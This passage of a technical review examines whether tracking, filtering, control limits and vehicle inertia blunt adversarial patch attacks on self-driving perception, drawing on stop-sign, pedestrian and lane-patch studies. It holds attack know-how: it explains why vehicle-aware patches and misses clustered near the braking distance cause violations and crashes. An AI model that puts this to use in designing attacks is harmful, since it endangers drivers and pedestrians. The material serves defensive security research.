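These calculations assume that each frame fails independently and at the same rate. Real failures are not independent, and their rate changes with distance. In the stop-sign measurements, one printed patch made YOLO v5 miss the sign in 41% of frames on average over the nine distance bands. The miss rate was 96% between 30 and 35 m, 52% between 25 and 30 m, 12% between 20 and 25 m, and close to zero between 5 and 20 m.

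At 35 mph the car spends about six frames in each 5 m band. If the miss rate were a uniform 41%, the chance of missing all six would be 0.5%. At the rate measured between 30 and 35 m the chance is 79%, and at the rate measured between 20 and 25 m it is about 3 in a million. The clustering helped the car here because the long runs of misses came far from the sign, where they mainly delayed the creation of a track. A patch with the same average miss rate would be much more dangerous if the misses were concentrated close to the sign.

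Detectors also tend to miss neighbouring frames together, an effect that Wang and colleagues left out of their simulations. A simple way to include it is to let *p* be the overall chance of missing a frame and *a* the chance of missing a frame when the previous one was missed. The chance of missing *n* given frames in a row is then *p* × *a*ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.9, an assumed value that makes the average gap ten frames long, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or 18%, compared with 0.07% if misses were independent.

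The correction is larger still for long runs. With 70% of frames missed and the same *a*, a run of 60 misses has a chance of about 0.14%, almost three million times the estimate that assumes independent misses. A long gap is therefore possible even when the average miss rate is low.

However, clustering makes tracks easier to create, because detections cluster too. When 70% of frames are missed, the chance of detecting an object in four given consecutive frames rises from 0.8% to about 14%. A designer choosing *H* and *R* from recorded data needs the distribution of gap lengths at each distance, which a per-frame success rate does not provide.

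### What coasting costs

The position estimate of a coasting track gets worse with every missed frame, which limits the protection a large *R* can give. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) explains that during a gap, the filter in SORT, a simple and popular tracker, takes its own prediction as the new estimate. Any error in the velocity then adds to the position error in every frame, so the variance of the position grows with the square of the number of missed frames.

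Cao and colleagues calculate that a ten-frame gap can shift the estimated position by as much as the width of a nearby pedestrian, even if each position estimate is off by only about a pixel. A shift that large would be unusual, since their formula gives a typical shift of about 14 pixels and the pedestrian is roughly 50 pixels wide. They also found that a track often loses its object again soon after recovering it, because the velocity estimate is still wrong.

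A change of speed during the gap causes a larger error. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² just as the detector loses it, and the tracker keeps assuming constant velocity, the predicted position is off by ½ × 5 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds.

| Length of gap | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.2 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | 10 m/s |

The errors are unsafe because the track shows the braking car farther away and moving faster than it is. They also limit how much of a long reserved age the tracker can use. With the minimum overlap of 0.1 from *Immortal Tracker*, a car 4.5 m long stops matching its own track once the prediction is off by 3.7 m, which happens after 1.2 seconds. If the detector finds the car again after that, the tracker treats it as a new object and needs *H* more frames to report it, while the old track continues along empty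 road until *R* runs out.

Jia and colleagues saw a related effect in recorded driving video. When they simply hid a vehicle from the detector, the tracker failed to recover it in up to about 25% of cases, even though the gap was shorter than *R*. They attribute this to changes in the vehicle's heading during the gap, after which the vehicle no longer matched the tracker's prediction.

A stop sign does not brake or turn, so coasting should add less error, provided that the tracker works in road coordinates. A tracker that works in pixels has to predict how the sign grows in the image, which is far from linear. At 35 mph, a sign first lost at 20 m becomes 1.31 times as wide in the image after 0.3 seconds, while a straight-line prediction gives 1.23 times. After one second, the sign is 4.6 times as wide and the prediction is 1.8. Intel's *How to configure tracker* describes a tracker for fixed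 cameras that makes a similar allowance for motion. By default, it keeps a static object for 1.6 seconds without a measurement and a moving one for only 0.8 seconds.

Finally, a track can survive in memory without reaching the planner. *Immortal Tracker* never deletes a track, which cut vehicle identity changes on the Waymo validation data from 2,891 to 114. But it outputs only tracks that matched a detection in the current frame, so that its predictions cannot create false objects. A planner connected to it would lose the vehicle at the first missed frame and get it back under the same identity when it is detected again. *R* therefore measures the car's tolerance to missed frames only if the tracker keeps publishing tracks while they coast.

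## What do the controller and the vehicle's inertia add?

Trackers let some errors through, such as a misplaced object that still matches its track or a nonexistent object that the detector reports often enough for the tracker to start a track. These errors reach the planner, the controller and the wheels. All three respond slowly compared with the time between camera frames, so an error that lasts one frame has little effect on the car's path, but one that lasts a second has much more.

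### Mass, command limits and smoothing

The brakes and steering change a car's acceleration, which takes time to build up into speed, and speed takes time to build up into distance. Suppose faulty software makes a car accelerate and brake in a smooth cycle that peaks at 3.5 m/s². If each cycle takes 10 seconds, the car swings 8.9 m to either side of its intended position. The swing falls to 8.9 cm with a one-second cycle and to less than a millimetre with a cycle of a tenth of a second. The car therefore acts as a low-pass filter, a system that passes slow changes and suppresses fast ones.

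Driving software also limits acceleration and braking. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the check that openpilot applies to commands before they reach the car. The check blocks acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s². At that braking limit, one wrong frame at 20 frames a second slows the car by 0.18 m/s and leaves it 4 mm behind where it would have been. A full second of wrong frames slows it by 3.5 m/s and leaves it 1.75 m behind.

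For steering, the rate of change matters more. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested a version of openpilot that could turn the steering wheel by at most 0.25° every 10 ms, or 1.25° per camera frame. They calculate that at 45 mph, one wrong lane detection would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next frame, even if it led the controller to request 90°.

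The car eventually moves farther, because the wheel also takes time to turn back. A movement of 0.3 mm in 50 ms corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 0.24 m/s². If the next frame is correct and the wheel returns at the same rate, the car drifts at about 1 cm/s, which is still harmless, until the controller straightens it.

These limits cap the effect one frame can have on the vehicle, however large the error, whereas a Kalman filter does not cap the influence of one measurement. Other parts of the system smooth the commands without capping them. openpilot's lane-detection network carries over information from earlier frames, and its steering controller starts each calculation from the previous solution. Sato and colleagues conclude that neither feature would stop a single wrong frame from producing a very large steering angle, and they credit the rate limit with preventing this.

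The limits also slow corrections. Åström's (2020) lecture slides, *Feedback Fundamentals*, list the size and rate of actuation among the fundamental limitations of any feedback system.

### Feedback corrects the car but follows the sensor

A lane-keeping controller measures the car's distance from the lane centre and steers to reduce it. Two kinds of error can enter this loop. A disturbance, such as a gust of wind, really moves the car, while a sensor error changes only the measured position. Let *y* be the car's true distance from the lane centre, *d* the displacement that the disturbance would cause without steering, and *n* the sensor error. Then, following the derivation that Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, gives,

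*y* = *S* *d* − *T* *n*, with *S* = 1/(1 + *L*) and *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

The loop gain *L* is the combined response of the controller and the car at a given frequency. *S* is the sensitivity function and *T* the complementary sensitivity function. (The letters are standard in control theory and have nothing to do with the covariance *S* and frame interval *T* of the Kalman filter.)

The two fractions, *S* and *T*, add up to one. When *L* is large, *S* is close to zero and the controller removes almost all of the disturbance. But *T* is close to one, so the car moves by almost the full sensor error, in the opposite direction. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that no controller can make both functions small at the same frequency. Åström says one of the bad properties of feedback is that it "feeds measurement noise into the system".

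Designers can usually accept this because disturbances tend to be slow and measurement noise fast, so they make *L* large at low frequencies and small at high ones. Dahleh and colleagues describe the crossover frequency, where *L* has a magnitude of one, as a crude measure of the loop's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it can follow. A detection that flickers from frame to frame lies well above the bandwidth of a steering loop, but a lane line that stays in the wrong place for several seconds lies below it, where the car is designed to respond.

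### A false offset of half a metre

The simplest steering loop moves the car towards the apparent lane centre at a sideways speed equal to the measured offset divided by a time constant *τ*. If *τ* is 1 s, the crossover frequency is 0.16 Hz, or one cycle every six seconds. The table gives the magnitudes of *T* and *S* for this loop. The last row is for the fastest alternation that a camera running at 20 frames a second can record.

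| Frequency | Time per cycle | Share of a sensor error that moves the car (*T*) | Share of a disturbance that remains (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 Hz | 50 s | 99% | 12% |
| 0.16 Hz | 6 s | 71% | 71% |
| 1 Hz | 1 s | 16% | 99% |
| 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 1.6% | 100% |

The shares in a row can add up to more than 100% because *S* and *T* are complex numbers, which describe the timing of a response as well as its size. Lanari notes in *Performance* that their magnitudes need not sum to one.

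Now suppose that the car is in the centre of its lane and the lane detector suddenly reports it 0.5 m too far to the right. The car moves left, and after *t* seconds it has travelled

0.5 × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)) metres.

After 50 ms, or one frame, the car has moved about 2 cm, and after one second about 32 cm. If the error lasts, the car settles half a metre left of centre, where the detector reports that it is centred.

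The first correct frame after the error shows the car's real offset. The controller then steers back as it would from any other displacement, removing 63% of the remaining offset each second.

| Length of the false offset | Car's displacement when it ends | Displacement one second later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 2.4 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 0.25 s | 11 cm | 4 cm |
| 0.5 s | 20 cm | 7 cm |
| 1 s | 32 cm | 12 cm |
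| 2 s | 43 cm | 16 cm |

If a gust pushed the car 0.5 m to the right, this controller would also move it 32 cm to the left within a second, as it should. The controller receives the same offset value in both cases, so it can't correct a real displacement and ignore a false one.

A real car has to turn its wheels and change its heading before it can move sideways, so a loop with two half-second lags is a slightly better model. In this model, the car has moved only 2 mm when a one-frame error ends, but it keeps drifting and reaches 1.8 cm about half a second later. A one-second error displaces it by a maximum of 32 cm, as before. So the extra inertia mostly delays the movement, and a test that measured the car's position only at the end of the error would miss most of the effect.

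The car also needs time and space to recover through new observations. This works if the car is still in its lane, can still detect the lane lines and has not hit anything. A displacement of 32 cm is harmless in a wide, empty lane but may be dangerous beside a parked truck.

### Decisions that a threshold triggers

In the steering example, halving the error would halve the movement. Emergency braking starts when a number crosses a threshold, so its response isn't proportional to the error.

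Chen and colleagues based their automatic emergency brake on published guidelines. It divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. The system applies 90% braking when the time to collision falls below *v*/3.8 seconds, 95% below *v*/5.8 and full braking below *v*/9.8, where *v* is the car's own speed in metres per second. At 35 mph, these thresholds are 4.1, 2.7 and 1.6 seconds.

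Suppose this brake relies on the tracker from the earlier Kalman filter example. The car is travelling at 35 mph, 25 m behind a slower vehicle, and closing at 5 m/s. The time to collision is 5 seconds, so the brake stays off. If one measurement places the vehicle 0.5 m too close, the estimated time to collision falls to 4.5 seconds and the brake still stays off. An error four times as large, 2 m, lowers the estimate to 3.4 seconds, mainly because the tracker overestimates the closing speed, and the system commands 90% braking.

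The effect of the error then depends on when the system is designed to release the brake. With correct measurements, the estimate rises above the threshold again after two frames. If the brake releases at that point, the car loses less than 1 m/s. But a designer may prefer to hold the brake once it has been applied, because releasing it too early in a real emergency could be fatal. The same error would then stop the car in about 2.2 seconds and 17 m at 7 m/s², possibly with another vehicle close behind. Researchers have made cars brake by showing images on a roadside billboard for less than a second.

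Thresholds therefore remove most small errors completely and greatly amplify a few. Which of these happens depends on how close the situation already was to the threshold, and the linear analysis leaves this out. Collisions also depend on the existing margin, since a delay that uses up a few metres causes a collision only if the car has no more than that to spare.

### Random faults and selected faults

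Researchers can test these arguments by fault injection, in which they corrupt a value inside the driving software and record what the car does. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in simulators with two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They called a run hazardous if the car came within 1 m of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 m from the lane centre.

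Jha and colleagues injected about 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. They give three reasons: the software recalculates its outputs so often that a passing fault has little time to reach the actuators, Kalman filtering and the PID controller smooth out what remains, and a wrong command does no harm in most driving situations.

This is weaker evidence about the controller and the vehicle than it seems. In 2,400 of the runs, the fault flipped bits in a graphics processor. Only 1.9% of these faults changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and another 7.35% crashed or froze the software. In the remaining runs, about nine in ten, no wrong command reached the car, so its inertia had no error to absorb. Only the 46 or so runs with wrong commands tested the later stages, and the car recovered in all of them.

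Jha and colleagues also corrupted the outputs of individual software modules for 10 to 100 frames in a row. Random values again caused no hazards, although in one Apollo scenario the largest deviation from the lane centre grew from 0.34 m to 0.7 m, close to the limit. A few runs became hazardous when a single output was held at an extreme value. In one DriveAV run, the throttle was wrong for 30 frames (4 seconds at the sensors' 7.5 frames a second), and the system later cancelled the extra speed by braking. In an Apollo run, also with 30 wrong frames, the vehicle had too little time left to stop.

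They then looked for single-frame faults that would be hazardous. Simulating all 41 types of fault in every frame would have taken 615 days for one scenario, so they used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how an error in one variable affects the others. For each frame and fault, the model predicted whether the car's stopping distance would exceed the free distance ahead. Across three Apollo scenarios with 7,200 frames, it selected 561 faults in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) were hazardous, and 95% of the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian.

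All 460 hazardous faults occurred in 68 frames, fewer than 1% of the total. These included frames in which the system had just registered a pedestrian or was beginning to brake. In one motorway example, another vehicle cut in and reduced the safety margin from 20 m to 2 m, and a single wrong throttle command then led to a crash.

The two results are compatible, but they come from different sets of faults. The three scenarios offered 295,200 combinations of frame and fault, and the 460 hazards are 0.16% of these. At that rate, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about eight hazards. The random runs produced none, which suggests that many of their faults were milder, as the bit flips clearly were.

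Of the selected faults, 24% were in the throttle command, 18% in the input to the PID controller, and 15% in the obstacle's class after sensor fusion. The model never selected faults in the camera's own object classification. In this system, which also had lidar, one frame of camera error apparently had little chance of causing a collision, but an error that entered after fusion and tracking could cause one when the margin was small, despite the controller and the car's mass.

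A more recent study, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025), also bypassed the tracking stage. It simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. In 9,661 of the 18,356 simulations, errors were injected into the vehicle positions that the control program received. Missed vehicles, blind regions, rotated positions, phantom vehicles and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Misjudged distances reduced the clearance between vehicles without significantly increasing collisions.

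The car in this study had to choose a gap in the traffic and drive into it. This is another decision that one wrong input can trigger and later frames may not be able to undo. Some of the errors came and went between 14.5 ms control cycles, while others lasted for the whole run. The overall results therefore show that errors at this point in the system are dangerous, but not how brief a dangerous error can be.

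### A road patch that works in frame after frame

Sato and colleagues studied a lasting error. They designed patches that looked like dirty road repairs and made openpilot's lane detector output a lane bending to one side. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. At 65 mph, a car takes 1.2 seconds to cross a 36 m patch, and the camera sees the patch before the car reaches it.

If such an error turns the wheel further in the same direction with every frame, the sideways acceleration rises steadily and the distance moved sideways grows with the cube of time. At 45 mph, the steering limit allows about 1 cm of sideways movement in the first quarter of a second, 10 cm in half a second and 80 cm in a full second. Twenty wrong frames in a row can therefore move the car thousands of times as far as one. The half-metre offset in the earlier example was less dangerous because the car stopped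 moving sideways once it reached the false centre, whereas a lane that appears to bend in every new frame keeps the car moving sideways.

Each camera frame also depends on how the car responded to earlier ones. Once the car has steered left, the next image shows the road from farther left and at a different angle. A patch that worked only from the original viewpoint could lose its effect once the car responded. Sato and colleagues therefore used a simple model of the car's motion to predict what the camera would see along the altered path. With patches 36 m long, those designed this way succeeded in all scenarios, while those designed for varied views of a single frame succeeded in half. Closed-loop driving therefore offers some protection, but only against patches designed without accounting for how the car's movement changes the camera's view.

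Sato and colleagues tested 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, using the motion model to simulate the car's response. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. This required a deviation of 0.735 m on highways and 0.285 m on local roads. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how visible the patch was, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier after 0.97 seconds at 65 mph and an oncoming truck after 1.36 seconds at 45 mph.

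*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), an earlier short version of the work, reports that a deviation of 0.745 m took 0.9 seconds at 78 mph, 1.0 seconds at 65 mph and 1.3 seconds at 45 mph. If the steering limit were the only restriction, the shortest possible times would be about 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 seconds. The limit therefore accounts for most of the delay, and the rest of the control system added only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

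Sato and colleagues replaced the lane detector's output on a Toyota Camry travelling at 28 mph with a recorded sequence of wrong outputs from the simulator, rather than driving the car over a printed patch. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and in none of ten trials without the wrong outputs. Its forward collision warning sounded in five of the trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency brake never activated. Carmakers set such brakes conservatively to avoid false alarms, so the brakes can also fail to activate before a real collision.

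Chen and colleagues later tested a newer version, openpilot 0.9.7, in simulation. They altered the network's predicted road curvature by 3% while the car crossed the patch area, again without using patches. Without safety interventions, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in all 120 runs. It also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any injected error, so the simulated system had little margin to begin with. Emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented 41% of the accidents, usually because the car was also closing on the vehicle ahead and stopped before it left the lane. A simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 48%, and one who reacted within a second prevented 78%.

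## Does this filtering explain why attacks that fool a detector fail to change driving?

Filtering only partly explains why these attacks fail to change driving. In the best-known experiments, simulated cars stopped for patched signs mainly because the detector still found the sign before the car had to brake. The tracker's memory was decisive in some runs, but smoothing by the Kalman filter or the controller explains little. Most of the evidence comes from two simulation studies published in 2022 and 2023 by overlapping teams.

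### The 2022 tests: a track that outlasted the detections

Shen and colleagues tested three published ways of hiding a stop sign (ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB). Their simulated car had a camera detector, a Kalman-filter tracker with *H* = 4 and *R* = 40, a lane-following planner and standard controllers. It approached the sign at 10 to 30 mph, ten times in each configuration. For ShapeShifter and RP2, they placed the altered sign in the simulator under different light and weather. They could not reproduce SIB, so they deleted detections at the rates its inventors had reported.

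The RP2 and SIB attacks never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, although it hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m at every speed. Shen and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the tracker. The detector had found the sign from farther away, so the tracker was still following it when the detections stopped. The tracker drops an object after 40 missed frames, or two seconds. A car covers 9 m in that time at 10 mph but 27 m at 30 mph, so only the slowest car lost the track.

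This is real protection against a temporary error, but it comes from the tracker's count of missed frames and owes nothing to smoothing.

One version of the car also used a map that contained the stop sign, and it stopped in every run, even at 10 mph. A map would protect equally well against an error that lasted for the whole approach, so this result is not evidence for or against filtering.

### The 2023 study: real footage and a simulated car

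*On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, which Wang, Luo and colleagues presented at a conference in 2022, reported that RP2 and a newer design, FTE, had no effect on a simulated car at common speeds. The full study followed a year later.

Wang and colleagues started with footage of approaches to full-size printed stop signs with RP2, SIB and FTE patches, which they filmed with a phone on sunny days. They measured detection rates in nine distance bands between 45 m and 4 m, using at least 400 frames for each rate.

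The researchers then used SVL, a driving simulator, which supplied the sign's true position at each step. They deleted that detection at random, with the probability they had measured for the car's current distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo, a PID speed controller and a standard steering controller. The car made ten approaches at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, from random starting positions.

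The next table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the patched sign and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Patch and detector | All distances | 20–25 m | 15–20 m | 10–15 m | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 99.9% | 65.4% | 23.8% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 57.1% | 12.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 61.8% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
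| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues say that no patch caused violations "when the benign performs well", meaning when the car stops reliably for a clean sign. Their later comparison includes only such cases, so it leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. In the excluded cases, the detector's normal range was apparently too short for the speed, so the car could fail to stop even without a patch.

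*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites the study as showing that attacks with more than 70% misdetection can fail in a full pipeline. But YOLO v2's limited range caused most of those misdetections, as explained earlier, so the attacks themselves added far less than 70% for the later stages to absorb.

### Why the braking distance matters

According to Wang and colleagues, the zeros occurred because the tracker always had a track of the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. It had one because the patches worked poorly near that distance. From 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and between 15 and 20 m YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames.

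A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. The study used two braking rates, 3.4 m/s² (gentle) and 6 m/s² (hard).

| Speed | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

The RP2 patch shows that an attack's average score is a poor guide to its effect at these distances. The patch had the highest overall score, but it did not reduce detection in the last stretch where detecting the sign could still help. At 25 mph, the car must detect the sign by the time it is 10 m away. Between 10 and 15 m, YOLO v2 detected the patched sign in 76.2% of frames and the clean one in 71.3%.

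Wang and colleagues also varied the braking force and tracker settings for the FTE patch on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, while the patch and detection rates stayed the same. The car stopped in every run with hard braking, but with gentle braking it crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings (*R* = 6), 50% with Autoware.AI's (*R* = 5) and 40% with the research setting (*R* = 40).

Braking distance helps explain the difference. At 20 m the car had just passed through a range of distances where the detector found the patched sign in 88% of frames, but at 36 m the detector had not found the sign at all.

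The explanation isn't exact, however. If 3.4 m/s² had been a strict limit, the car should have crossed the line in every run, because it needed 36 m to stop and the detector never found the patched sign beyond 35 m. The simulated car must have been able to stop somewhat faster than the formula implies. There is also no result for the gentle brakes with a clean sign. YOLO v5 found the clean sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 m, so the car might have run some clean signs too.

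The tracker settings made no clear difference. The car committed four violations in ten runs with *R* = 40 and two in ten with *R* = 6, a difference that chance easily explains. If a long memory had been protecting the car, *R* = 40 should have done much better. Detection of this sign improved steadily as the car approached, so the tracker rarely had to cover a long gap in detections, and the outcome depended on how early it could create the track.

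In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the filtering the same but designed new patches to account for the vehicle. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. With YOLO v5, the car crossed the line in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all of them at 35 mph. At 25 mph it did so in only 10%, even after a further change to the patch. The tracker, planner and controllers, which had apparently kept the older patches from working, gave little protection against the new ones except at the lowest speed.

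### Pedestrians: older patterns that did cause collisions

The claim that existing attacks have no effect on the vehicle applies to stop signs. In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. They tested the original pattern and a redesigned one, again with ten approaches per case.

The original pattern led to a collision in 42 of 90 runs, or about 47%, and the redesigned one in 82%. Neither figure is compared with the collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so the detector's normal misses may have caused some of the collisions.

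The difference between signs and pedestrians fits the braking-distance explanation. Between 20 and 25 m, YOLO v5 missed the patterned pedestrian in 37% of frames but the FTE sign in only 12%. Between 15 and 20 m, the figures were 37% and 0.3%.

A short calculation can test this further. It assumes that the tracker needs four detections in a row, that frames fail independently at the measured rates, and that the car brakes at 6 m/s². The table gives the chance that the tracker has not yet created a track when the car reaches its braking distance, and the share of simulated runs with the original pattern that ended in a collision.

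| Speed | YOLO v2, no track / collision | YOLO v3, no track / collision | YOLO v5, no track / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 45% / 20% | 1% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 30% / 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 99% / 80% | 70% / 60% |

The calculation reproduces most of the pattern even though it leaves out the Kalman filter, the planner and the controller. It is somewhat pessimistic, predicting a late track in up to about 30% of runs with the older sign patches, where the simulator recorded no violations. The car apparently had a few frames to spare, perhaps because it could brake a little harder than the assumed rate. The rest of the pipeline needs to account only for those few frames.

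### Ten runs, random frames and one camera

Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence that violations are rare. If the true violation rate were 26%, ten runs would still produce no violations about one time in twenty. The later comparison includes six combinations of an older patch, a detector and a speed, for a total of 60 runs without a violation. If all six had the same true rate, that rate could still be nearly 5%. A car that ran one stop sign in twenty would be unfit for the road, so the study can show that these patches were unreliable, but it can't show that they were harmless.

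Deleting frames at random is a bigger problem, because it keeps gaps short even when the miss rate is high. At a 60% miss rate, the average gap lasts two and a half frames, or an eighth of a second.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) bypassed the perception software in Apollo 3.5 and gave its planner the true positions of other road users, with artificial errors added. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while that vehicle disappeared and reappeared in the data. The researchers varied the average length of the gaps separately from the share of time the vehicle was missing, and ran each case at least 30 times.

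Raising the detection rate reduced collisions until the rate reached about 75%, after which further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap between detections mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. A simulation that produces only short gaps therefore leaves out the errors most likely to cause a crash.

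Short gaps can still be dangerous. In another scenario, a pedestrian walked across the road. The detector found the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the chance of this approached one in two, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path and did not brake. In the first scenario, the planner needed to know only that the other vehicle was there, because it was always directly ahead.

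Whether real misses are independent depends on their cause. According to *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, position errors due to rain can count as independent within a rainy drive, but a reflective car body causes the same problem in frame after frame. A printed patch is more like the reflective car body.

With the SIB patch, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 m. If the misses are scattered, nearly every approach at 30 mph yields a track in time. But the same average could arise if the light or the angle made the detector miss the sign throughout that range in about one approach in ten, and in those approaches the car would reach its braking distance without a track. Replaying whole recorded approaches, instead of drawing each frame at random, would distinguish these cases. The calculation in the pedestrian table also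 assumes independent frames, so its agreement with the simulation does not support that assumption.

All the 2023 sign footage came from one phone model in sunny weather, and the distances at which a patch works can change completely with the setup. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, filmed a patch of the redesigned type from a car, using a different camera and a YOLO detector. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, and hid it in every frame between 8 and 4 m. In the 2023 measurements on YOLO v5, the redesigned patch was highly effective between 20 and 25 m and had no effect between 5 and 10 m. The older patches may therefore have performed poorly at short range partly because of the 2023 camera and detectors.

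### Patches that never fooled the detector

Some attacks fail before filtering matters. The clearest example in the 2023 study is the SIB patch on Faster R-CNN, which raised the miss rate only beyond 40 m. Wang and colleagues suspect that the patch transferred badly from its inventors' version of the network to the one they tested. Because the patch had so little effect on the detector, the car's stops in those runs are not evidence for or against the tracker.

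Evidence on whether attacks transfer between detectors is mixed. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches that hide pedestrians. One made for YOLO v5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLO v2, but patches made for YOLO detectors succeeded only 4 to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between these two families in both directions. Poor transfer is therefore a common reason for attacks to fail, but designers can't rely on it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports that 28 of 30 test combinations had no effect on commercial cars, and also identifies a memory for signs as a likely cause.

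Printing weakens patches too. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured two detectors' average confidence in their detections. YOLO v3's was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a patch inserted digitally and 0.88 with the same patch printed on paper. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. Printing removed more than three quarters of the patch's effect on each detector. This can explain why a patch that works digitally fails on the road, but it can't explain the zeros in the 2023 study, because that study's miss rates already came from printed signs.

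### Other information that overrules the camera

Sensor fusion can't explain the 2023 result either, because the simulated car relied on the camera to find the sign. Fusion could protect a car that has lidar or a map, as the 2022 test with a map showed.

Two of the three driving programs that Wong and colleagues tested, TCP and NEAT, had a different safeguard, the GPS steering rule described earlier. The researchers calculate that this rule alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in a simulated town.

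Their results for NEAT come closest to showing a controller absorbing the effect of a patch. The patch weakened the right turn that the network predicted, but the steering command stayed normal even with the GPS rule switched off. The researchers think the PID controller was probably responsible. With the rule still off, they replaced the network's prediction with a constant wrong direction, and the car left its lane. The controller apparently absorbed a modest error but followed a large, lasting one, as feedback theory predicts.

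The same protections did not help when the attacker's goal was to stop the car. Patches on the road made all three tested programs stop the car. A GPS rule that corrects the direction of travel does not prevent the car from braking for a false reason.

### Later closed-loop tests

Wu and colleagues came closest to a replication. In CARLA, another driving simulator, they tested a patch of the redesigned type against a car that approached a stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for the clean sign at every speed, a comparison that the 2023 brake tests lacked.

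With the patch, the undefended car missed more stops at higher speeds. At 40 km/h (25 mph) it missed more than half of them, even when the researchers adjusted the patch's brightness to be closer to its surroundings, which weakens it. Running the detector less often had little effect compared with speed, which again suggests that the distance at which the car registers the sign matters more than the number of frames it can average. Wu and colleagues' results confirm that a redesigned patch can defeat a simple confirmation rule. They did not test the older patches, so their results do not show whether the original findings of zero would hold up.

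*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a car with no such rule. The car drove at 85 km/h and braked at a constant rate once it detected a stop sign with enough confidence. It stopped for the clean sign but ran the altered one. Stopping from that speed at 6 m/s² takes about 46 m, so a car that first detects the sign at closer range can't stop in time, with or without a tracker.

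Attacks that use false signs show the same contrast between older and newer methods. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used Shen and colleagues' simulation platform to compare several ways of making a car stop for a sign that was not there. The earlier methods never stopped the car, while the new one stopped it in every trial.

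In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), the number of false detections was a poor guide to the car's behaviour. The study tested a driving program based on a language model, using printed patterns on the clothes of two simulated pedestrians. When the pedestrians stood still, the program reported a stop sign about 26 times per run, but the car did not stop in any of the ten runs. When they moved along with the car, the program reported a stop sign about 22 times per run, and the car stopped in five of the ten. The researchers attribute this to the pattern staying in view for longer and slowing the car before it reached the junction. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only ten runs per case and the car also stopped in three of ten with a similar picture that lacked the adversarial pattern.

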